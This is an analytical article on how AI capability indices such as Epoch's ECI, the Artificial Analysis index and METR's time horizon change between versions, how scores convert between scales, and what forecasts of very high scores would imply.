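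| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 percentage points | 1.9 points |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo points | 0.7 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 points |

Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, as in chess. The AA-Briefcase calculation uses the current conversion, in which 2,000 Elo points span 0% to 100%. The six effects add up to 5.9 points, so the effects of the remaining tests must roughly cancel out.

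More than a third of this lead comes from Astra's lower hallucination rate. When Astra didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 92% for Sol. Version 4.1.1 already gave this measure a weight of 4%, which by itself would have put Astra 1.6 points ahead. Since the two models tied in that version, Astra must have done worse than Sol on other tests. One was GDPval-AA, which had a fifth of the weight and on which Astra was about 45 Elo points behind.

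Artificial Analysis also wanted to make the index harder to game. The weight of tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. A model trained on public test questions would drop more than others after this change, but a larger drop could also reflect real differences in skill.

Even a change of grader can move scores. Version 4.1.1, released in August, kept the same set of tests but replaced the language models that grade three of them and updated τ³-Banking. Artificial Analysis reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the two-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and the joint leaders on version 4.3.

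Larger changes have come about twice a year. The January 2026 overhaul removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that developers had often cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Version 5.0 followed in October. Artificial Analysis's version history shows that by then every test from version 4.1.1, released about two months earlier, had been removed or changed.

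The ECI changes in small steps whenever Epoch refits it. Artificial Analysis instead keeps a model's score nearly fixed within a version and lets it jump between versions. It even freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model, so later entrants don't affect the rating. This approach makes the jumps easy to see, but scores from either side of a jump must be converted before they can be compared.

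### What price statisticians do

Statistical offices have the same problem when they replace the basket of goods behind a price index. They solve it by chain-linking, which means pricing both baskets in the same month and scaling the new index to match the old one in that month. Suppose the old index is at 120 in December, and the office sets the new index to 100 in that month. It then multiplies all later values of the new index by 120/100, so a value of 105 in June becomes 126 in the joined series.

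The equivalent for AI is to run the same models on both versions of an index. Published scores on versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 are available for five leading models.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 0.77 |

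No single factor converts both models' old scores to their new ones, because Fable 5.1 had 66 and Astra had 61, but both now have 53. Fable 5.1's ratio, 53/66, would give Astra 49, which is 4 points too low, and Astra's ratio, 53/61, would give Fable 5.1 57, which is 4 points too high. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since the ratio is at most 0.82 for Fable 5.1 and at least 0.85 for Astra.

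A more complicated formula wouldn't help. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on the old version, so any formula would give them the same converted score, but they scored 53 and 47 on the new version.

Chain-linking works for prices because a statistical office mainly wants to follow the average price of a basket of goods, not to compare individual goods such as bread and milk. An AI index can likewise use an average factor, 0.81 for these five models, to continue a graph of the typical leading score. But most readers want to compare particular models, and a model's score converted with this factor can be off by several points.

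The graph also depends on which model marks the switch between versions. If someone plots OpenAI's best score and switches versions at Sol, Astra gets 61 × 53/47 = 69 points, 13% more than Sol. If they switch one model later, Astra keeps its 61 points and shows no gain over Sol.

Price statisticians have a related difficulty when quality improves through new products. Zhu compared two ways of measuring the price of AI per token (a piece of text about the length of a short word) from January 2025 to July 2026. Following each model's price from month to month gave a fall of 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7%. Adjusting for the capability of the models on sale gave a fall of 0.51, or about 40%. The first method missed most of the change because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead released better models at similar prices.

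Converting scores between two versions of a capability index has to rely on models that have taken both, but progress on the index also comes from new models. If the new models have different strengths from the old ones, as Astra did, a conversion based on the old ones will give them the wrong scores.

### METR's new set of tasks

METR's time horizon changed much less when METR moved to a larger set of tasks, with more long ones, in January 2026. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose 11%, from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

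To estimate a time horizon, METR measures how long each task takes skilled people. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to this time and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Both figures for Opus 4.5 are therefore estimates of the same quantity, so readers can compare them directly. The scores of 66 and 53 on the Artificial Analysis index have no common unit because each is an average over a different set of tests.

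But the time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of five-hour programming tasks and 30% of five-hour research tasks. If the five-hour tasks are split equally between the two types, the model succeeds at half of them, so its time horizon is five hours. If three quarters are programming tasks, it succeeds at 60% overall and its time horizon is longer.

The human times have a similar weakness. A programmer who knows a piece of software may fix it in an hour when a newcomer needs a day, so the result can also change depending on whose times are used. Expressing the result in units of time shows what it is supposed to mean, but doesn't make two sets of tasks equivalent.

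### Scores that match and scores that are interchangeable

Educational testers distinguish two ways of converting scores between tests. Equating makes scores interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which version of a test someone took. A concordance only matches scores that correspond in a particular group of test-takers.

The psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set strict conditions for equating. Both tests must measure the same ability with equal reliability. Converting a score and then converting it back must return the original score. No test-taker should have a reason to prefer one test to the other. The conversion must be the same in every group of test-takers.

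Two editions of one exam, written to the same plan, can come close to meeting these conditions. The SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admission tests, differ too much in content to do so. Universities compare applicants who took different tests by using concordance tables, which match scores that are equally rare among students who took both. But a student who is good at one kind of question may do much better on one test than the tables suggest.

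Only a concordance is possible between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, because the new version tests a different mix of skills. A fairly simple one works for most of the models above. Weaker models fell further than strong ones: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 42 points on version 4.1 and 26 on version 4.3. A straight line through this model and Fable 5.1 gives:

new score = 26 + 1.125 × (old score − 42)

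A concordance can describe a group of models well and still be badly wrong about a new member of the group. The line predicts 47.4 for Sol, 48.5 for Fable 5 and 49.6 for Opus 5, all within 1.5 points of the actual scores. It also predicts 47.4 for Astra, which is almost 6 points too low.

The same distinction applies to rival indices. Zhu reports a high correlation, 0.930, between his capability scale and the ECI, but this leaves 1 − 0.930² = 13.5% of the variance unexplained. If the models' ECI scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, an ECI score estimated from his scale would typically be off by 12 × √0.135 = 4.4 points. An error that large hardly matters when comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, but it is larger than the gaps between most leading models.

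The two scales also share much of their evidence, because Zhu took his benchmark scores from Epoch's public collection. If a benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data, both scales could overrate the same models. So their agreement is better evidence that the choice of statistical method matters little than that either scale is correct.

Close agreement on ranking doesn't ensure agreement on the distances between models either. Removing six suspect benchmarks from Zhu's scale barely changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to his price index under two of his three methods of handling measurement error. A correlation of 0.930 between separate scales is therefore weak evidence that they agree on the pace of progress.

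### Converting ECI points into hours

The best-known conversion between two AI measures links the ECI to METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published a time horizon and randomly chose about 60% of them to fit the conversion. They kept the rest to check it. Using their raw capability scale, and with the time horizon in minutes, they found:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

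This gives a time horizon of about 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a raw capability of 1.81, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, at 2.65. These models are the ECI's anchors at 130 and 150, so a gain of 20 points multiplies the time horizon by about 22. That is 4.5 doublings, or 4.5 ECI points per doubling, close to Epoch AI's rough figure of 5.

The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizon, and six individual benchmarks appeared to predict it better. FrontierMath explained 97%, but it had only about ten models in common with METR's data. None of the six had more than 13, and a close fit is easy to get by chance with so few. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than simply predicting the average time horizon for every model.

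This conversion doesn't meet the conditions for equating. The ECI covers everything from factual knowledge to operating a computer, while METR's tasks are mostly long pieces of technical work. The conversion also changes depending on which measure is predicted from the other. Ho and colleagues predicted the time horizon from capability. Predicting capability from the time horizon would give a flatter line, because predictions from imperfect data stay closer to the average. With 85% of the variation explained, one doubling would then correspond to about 3.8 ECI points instead of 4.5.

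The conversion can be far off for a single model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5's ECI as 149.9, for which the formula predicts a time horizon of about 3 hours. METR estimated 4 hours and 49 minutes with its old tasks and 5 hours and 20 minutes with its new ones. The prediction is therefore too low by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, while METR's change of tasks raised its estimate by only 11%.

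Claude models tend to do better on agentic tasks than their general capability suggests, so they may have longer time horizons than other models with the same ECI. This could explain the discrepancy, but a single model isn't enough to show that the conversion differs between developers. One could check by fitting it separately for each. If the lines differed clearly, the conversion would fail the requirement that it be the same in every group.

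Epoch AI gives the rate of 5 points per doubling only for the time of the launch, and it could change if new models improve faster at long tasks than at short questions, or the reverse. The rate is somewhat uncertain even in the original data. Ho and colleagues put the doubling time of the time horizon at around five months in their main text, but their formula and rate of progress imply about four.

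### A finding tested on several scales

If a conclusion might depend on the scale, researchers can repeat the analysis with another scale instead of trying to convert the scores. *Frontier Lag* uses this approach to study how outdated the AI models in academic research are. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models, and compared each paper's models with the best model available at the time of the evaluation.

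Their main scale is the ECI. For the 12,668 papers with the necessary data, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). As checks, they also use the Artificial Analysis index and Chatbot Arena, which rates models by having people vote on pairs of answers.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they studied draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers tested only particular models. The odds of such a claim rose by 23% with each year of publication. The rise was also significant when the analysis included only papers whose models have a Chatbot Arena rating, and when it included only papers whose models have an Artificial Analysis score.

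This check shows that the rise isn't limited to papers about models the ECI covers. But the wording of an abstract doesn't depend on a model's score, so the check can't show whether the three scales agree about distances between models.

The claim that researchers usually test weaker models than the best available requires only that an index rank models correctly. The claim that this gap is growing also requires a point to represent the same amount of capability at every level of the index. Suppose researchers test a model that scores 120 in a 2024 paper, when the best model scores 130, and one that scores 145 in a 2026 paper, when the best scores 160. The gap grows from 10 points to 15. But if each point above 130 represented half as much capability as a point below it, the gap in capability would shrink from the equivalent of 10 lower points to 7.5, although researchers would still be testing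 outdated models in both years.

The indices also have no common unit, so a 10-point gap on the ECI isn't equivalent to a 10-point gap on Chatbot Arena. Scores from the Artificial Analysis index would all have to come from one version, because Fable 5.1 lost 13 points when the version changed, which is more than the median gap in ECI points.

Missing dates may affect the size of the gap more than the choice of scale does. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available state when the researchers ran their evaluation, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for most of them. In the 746 papers that give the date and test a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the overall figure. Researchers who report dates may choose newer models, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the estimated dates are wrong. The gap is positive either way, but its size is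 uncertain on every scale.

### Anthropic's internal version of the ECI

A company can also apply Epoch's method to its own tests. Anthropic introduced an internal version of the ECI in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the web summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Other developers can't train on private tests, and Anthropic can add hard ones without waiting for someone to publish them. But outsiders can't check the questions, the scores or the balance of subjects. According to the summary, different reasonable selections of benchmarks can make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

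Anthropic links its internal results to Epoch's public data through the models and benchmarks that appear in both sets. Because few do, Anthropic's scale could be substantially shifted or stretched relative to Epoch's. The summary therefore warns that internal scores are not directly comparable with public ones. If a model scored 160 on Anthropic's internal index and a competitor scored 158 on Epoch's, the difference wouldn't show which model was more capable.

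Comparisons within the internal index are safer because they don't depend on the link in the same way. Anthropic uses them to look for an acceleration in AI progress by comparing the slopes of the trend before and after a chosen earlier model. An acceleration could be a sign that AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

| Model at the split | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
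|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are close to the 14 to 15 points a year on the public index. This suggests that a one-point difference means about the same on both indices, although their zero points could differ.

All three splits show faster progress after the break, but the size of the increase differs. The largest ratio depends mainly on the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which are about two months apart. At 67.4 points a year, that gain is about 11 points. An error of 4 points in it would change the annual rate by 24 points.

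Such an error is plausible because most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview. The summary describes the model's score as uncertain for this reason, even with hundreds of tests. It still presents the upward bend as real, and reports that Anthropic attributes it to advances by human researchers. The scores can't establish the cause, because they measure the finished model's capability regardless of whether people or AI systems did the work that produced it.

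## What a score far above today's could mean

The ECI has no maximum, as Epoch AI notes, so a model could in principle score 200 points, 34 more than GPT-6 Astra. People might forecast that score by extending the current trend, or Epoch might one day measure it. Anyone could look up the test results behind a measured score, but a forecast has no results behind it, so we have to calculate what it implies.

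### Predicted results at 180 and 200

The table uses the ECI formula with the earlier values for WeirdML (slope 0.08, difficulty 145.4) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21, difficulty 145.4), and for FrontierMath Tier 4 (slope 0.2, difficulty 161.6).

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% | 71% |
| 180 | 94% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 200 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

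A model at 180 and one at 200 would score almost the same on these tests. On Tier 4's 41 private problems, the model at 180 would miss about one and the model at 200 would miss none. The largest difference would be on WeirdML, at about 5 percentage points, but that is no larger than the typical noise in a single score if the benchmark's noise level is 0.1.

A test with a difficulty of 190 and a slope of 0.2 would separate the two models easily, with expected scores of 12% and 88%. But GPT-6 Astra would score about 1% on it, so the test's maintainers could not yet tell that its difficulty was 190. A forecast of 200 points implies that the model would solve half of a test with a difficulty of 200, but we can't infer from it what kind of tasks such a test would contain, because the fit estimates a test's difficulty only from the scores of models that have taken it.

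At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, the trend line reaches 180 around September 2027 and 200 in early 2029. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of about 11 to 16 points a year, so the line could reach 200 anywhere from late 2028 to late 2029. They found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just then. They note that slower growth in computing power could slow future progress, and that AI systems doing AI research could speed it up.

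Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, already bet on ECI scores. In an undated copy of *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, they gave a 28% chance to a top score between 170 and 175, 26% to one between 175 and 180, and 19% to anything higher. The market settles on the scores Epoch reports at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed its method or its benchmarks. If the scores change meaning, the person who settles the bets may adjust them. The traders are therefore predicting Epoch's future choices as well as future models, and neither the question nor its rules describe what a model at 180 could do.

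### How high a measured score can go

The formula has no upper limit, but any fixed set of tests has one in practice. Epoch's fit treats every score above 99.9% as 99.9%. Converting that score directly gives a capability of 178 on ARC-AGI (145.4 + 6.91/0.21) and 232 on WeirdML (145.4 + 6.91/0.08). Any model that solved every task on both tests would get these same two values, however capable it was.

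The full fit would probably give lower values, because it allows for noise. Under the noise distribution Epoch AI describes, with a noise level of 0.1, a recorded score of 99.9% is most likely to come from a model with an expected score of 98.8%. That corresponds to 167 points on ARC-AGI and 201 on WeirdML. With half as much noise, the values would be 171 and 213.

The cut-off is a technical choice. If Epoch lowered perfect scores to 99.99% instead, the direct conversion would give 189 and 261 points, even though the models' answers would be the same.

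Epoch's prior would do little to limit a score far above today's, because it is flat up to 50 on the raw scale. If the typical slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the flat range extends at least 240 ECI points above the average benchmark. The score of a model at the ceiling of every test would therefore depend largely on the prior's cut-off and the assumed noise.

In practice Epoch would not publish that result, because a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A model at 200 would score in that range only on tests with a difficulty between about 189 and 211 if their slope was 0.2, or between about 173 and 227 if it was 0.08. A published score of 200 would mean that the model still got some questions wrong on at least four tests, and readers could look at those tests to see what it could and couldn't do. The four tests need not cover different subjects, though.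 If all of them were in mathematics, the score would be weak evidence of the model's ability to do office work.

Another way to raise the limit is to use results that don't stop at 100%. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts Epoch's method to build an index that compares each agent's work with a human reference solution. For each run, the index uses both the measures on which the agent beat the reference and how far its final score was above or below the reference, so two agents that both beat the reference can still get different scores.

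On that index, ten points equal one logit, so a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Zero is set at the level of Kimi K2.7. The human reference has no score, because its code cannot outperform itself. An agent's margin over the reference is still limited wherever a best possible solution exists, since no agent can speed up a program that is already as fast as possible.

### Counting in jumps between familiar models

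Ho and colleagues use "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a unit, each about 24 ECI points. A model at 200 would be about two jumps above GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, one jump can raise a model's score from 8% to 92%, so two jumps would mean going from failing to nearly solving one set of tests, and then doing the same on a much harder set.

Anyone who has used both models has some sense of the first jump, but that experience doesn't cover the second. Ho and colleagues ask which tasks we should expect a system two jumps beyond the best current models to perform, and leave the question open. They also point out that people's impressions of a model depend partly on its speed and price, which the index leaves out. A user who remembers GPT-5 as a great improvement may be remembering features that would not come with a higher ECI score.

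### Converting a high score into hours of work

A time horizon seems more concrete. Under the conversions described earlier, it doubles every 5 ECI points (Epoch's rounded figure), every 4.5 (Ho and colleagues' published formula) or every 3.8 (predicting capability from the time horizon). The table starts all three from GPT-5, with a score of 150 and a time horizon of 3 hours.

| ECI | 5 points per doubling | Published formula | 3.8 points per doubling |
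|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 28 hours | 36 hours | 56 hours |
| 180 | 190 hours | 320 hours | 720 hours |
| 200 | 3,100 hours | 7,000 hours | 28,000 hours |

At 166 points the highest estimate is twice the lowest, and at 200 it is nine times the lowest. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a score of 200 could correspond to a task that takes a skilled person anywhere from a year and a half to fourteen years. All these figures assume that a relationship observed up to about GPT-5's level continues for another 50 points.

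Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to October 2028 and forecast a score of 4.4 raw units, or about 192 ECI points. They translate that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Their other figures reproduce both ends of that interval. GPT-5 scores 2.65 units. Adding three years of progress at 0.45 units a year gives 4.0 units, which the formula converts to 440 hours, or 2.6 weeks of 168 hours. At 0.67 units a year, the result is 4.66 units, or 30 weeks. The interval therefore appears to include uncertainty about the pace of progress but not about the conversion from units to time, so the real uncertainty is considerably larger.

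The central forecast of 17 weeks is less consistent. Adding three years at their average pace of 0.55 units a year gives 4.3 units, or about 8 weeks, while 17 weeks requires about 4.5 units. That difference of 0.2 units, less than 5 ECI points, is enough to double the forecast.

The word "weeks" can also mislead, because each week here is 168 hours long, while METR counts the hours people spend working. Seventeen of these weeks are about 2,900 hours, or 71 weeks of work at 40 hours a week.

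### Where METR stops giving a number

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It also added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, this is because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model had an even chance on each of five independent tasks, its measured success rate would typically be 22 percentage points away from its true rate.

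The published conversion equates about 161 ECI points with 16 hours. The leading models in September 2026 score higher than that, so METR's current tasks can't show whether the conversion still holds for them.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used aggregate benchmark scores to predict a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos, a month before METR published its result. The fit behind the prediction explained 97.7% of the variation among 14 reasoning-era models. METR's result is only a lower limit, so it is consistent with 16 hours but would be equally consistent with a prediction of 40 or 100.

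Even below 16 hours, the estimates are less precise than they look. METR (2026) found in March that most of the reasonable changes to its statistical model lower the recent 50% time horizons and many raise the 80% ones.

METR could add longer tasks, but it would struggle to confirm a time horizon of thousands of hours. It times skilled people on most of its tasks, and each task must be a single piece of work that they cannot easily divide, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. To confirm a time horizon of 7,000 hours, METR would need tasks that take one person three and a half years of full-time work, and the models being tested would be obsolete before anyone finished. METR could use expert estimates instead, as it already does for some tasks, but nobody could check those estimates in time either.

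A time horizon that long also wouldn't mean a model could work alone for years. As one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors explains in a January note from METR (2026), the measure describes how much human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and models usually finish much faster than people.

Forecasters can predict results on tasks directly, without converting from an index score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, and 2037 among the public. These forecasts could be wrong, but they specify the kind of work, its length and the success rate.

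### Placing people on the same scale

Another approach is to ask which people would get a given score. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used published human results to add groups of people to Ho and colleagues' fit as if they were models. It first removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests and visual puzzles that people find easy and models find hard.

| Group | Capability (raw units) | Human results behind it |
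|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | 3, including 34.5% on MMLU |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | 4, including 96.8% on GSM8K |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 3, including 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | 2, including 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 2, both 90% |

In the same fit, Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with domain experts, and GPT-5, at 2.81, was slightly below the committees. Ho and colleagues' conversion would put top performers at about 195 ECI points, although this is rough because the new fit gave GPT-5 a different raw value. A score of 200 would then be slightly above the top performers.

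That conclusion needs far more evidence than a top player's score on GeoBench, the image-based test, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's score on the MATH problems. The medallist took a mix of all difficulty levels, but the Lab used his result for the hardest level. By Zhu's count, at least half of the leading models scored above 95% on that level in 2025, so his result is unlikely to put top performers far above GPT-5. Most of their advantage probably comes from one person's skill at GeoBench, a test that the single scale predicts poorly even for AI models.

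The committees' level has similar weaknesses. The 35% on FrontierMath counts every problem that at least one team solved. The teams had about 40 participants in total, with internet access and four and a half hours. The committees' other result, 79.6% on a finance test, measures how often human experts agreed with each other.

The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the Lab removed. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests and the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. Adding invented but plausible scores for the missing tests moved most expert groups back above average humans, but average humans still looked too capable. A later version of this work used four skills instead of one.

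The Lab predicted models would reach the top performers' level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Meeting the October date would require a gain of about 0.8 units a year from GPT-5's release. At the 0.69 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the period after April 2024, models would reach that level in February 2028. At their overall average of 0.55, models would reach it in September 2028, about six months after the interval ends.

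One reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, even though the Lab had reported that models had surpassed them. The Lab replied that real experts, working with limited time, had scored lower than leading models on these closed-ended tests, but that this did not mean models could replace them at work. Mapping scores to human performance therefore helps interpret a high score only as a measure of skill at exam-like technical questions. It can't help interpret scores above those of the top human performers, because there are no people left to compare with.

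### Unsolved problems as tests

To measure a score of 200, Epoch would need tests that today's best models almost completely fail. Unsolved research problems are an obvious source, since no person has solved them yet. But the answers would be hard to check because no answer key exists.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched in September 2026, solves much of this problem for mathematics. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

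A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. These results don't show where the test belongs on the ECI scale. If its slope were 0.2, Astra's 3% would put the test's difficulty at about 183, and a model at 200 would be expected to solve 96% of the conjectures. If the slope were 0.08, the difficulty would be about 210, and a model at 200 would be expected to solve only 32%. So even someone who confidently forecast a score of 200 would not know whether the model would solve most of the conjectures.

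The score also depends on how much the testers spend. In additional attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. With a slope of 0.2, a score of 5 out of 68 would place the test almost 5 ECI points lower than a score of 2 out of 68.

Once an open problem is solved, future models may learn the solution in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch's remedy is to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data end and to compare all models on the rest.

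Removing all 17 conjectures keeps the comparison fair but makes linking harder. Of the 68 conjectures, 51 remain, and Astra's score from the benchmark run falls from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51. The removed conjectures include every problem that showed a difference between Astra and the other models. A future model might solve 20 of the remaining 51, but comparing that with Astra's zero would not show how many ECI points separate the two.

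Progress on the test may also come in jumps. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom consider it unlikely, but possible, that one new insight would solve all seven, which would raise a model's score by 10 percentage points.

Lean makes checking reliable, but it adds work that has little to do with finding the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of code to translate into Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model can therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test.

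Epoch's other collection of unsolved mathematics, FrontierMath: Open Problems, asks for objects that a program can check without Lean, such as a particular graph. Some of these objects may not exist, and Epoch estimates that 10 to 40% of the tasks are impossible for this reason. The highest achievable score could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 90%. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model can solve a task by disproving a false conjecture, so a task is impossible only if its conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

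Human judges can grade ordinary written proofs, but slowly. In the second round of First Proof, a project that uses problems its contributors have solved but not published, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions on ten problems. The organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new model. Most work outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean, so tests of legal advice or business strategy that are hard enough for a model scoring 200 would depend on human judges, who would also have to recognise when an answer was better than any they could have written.
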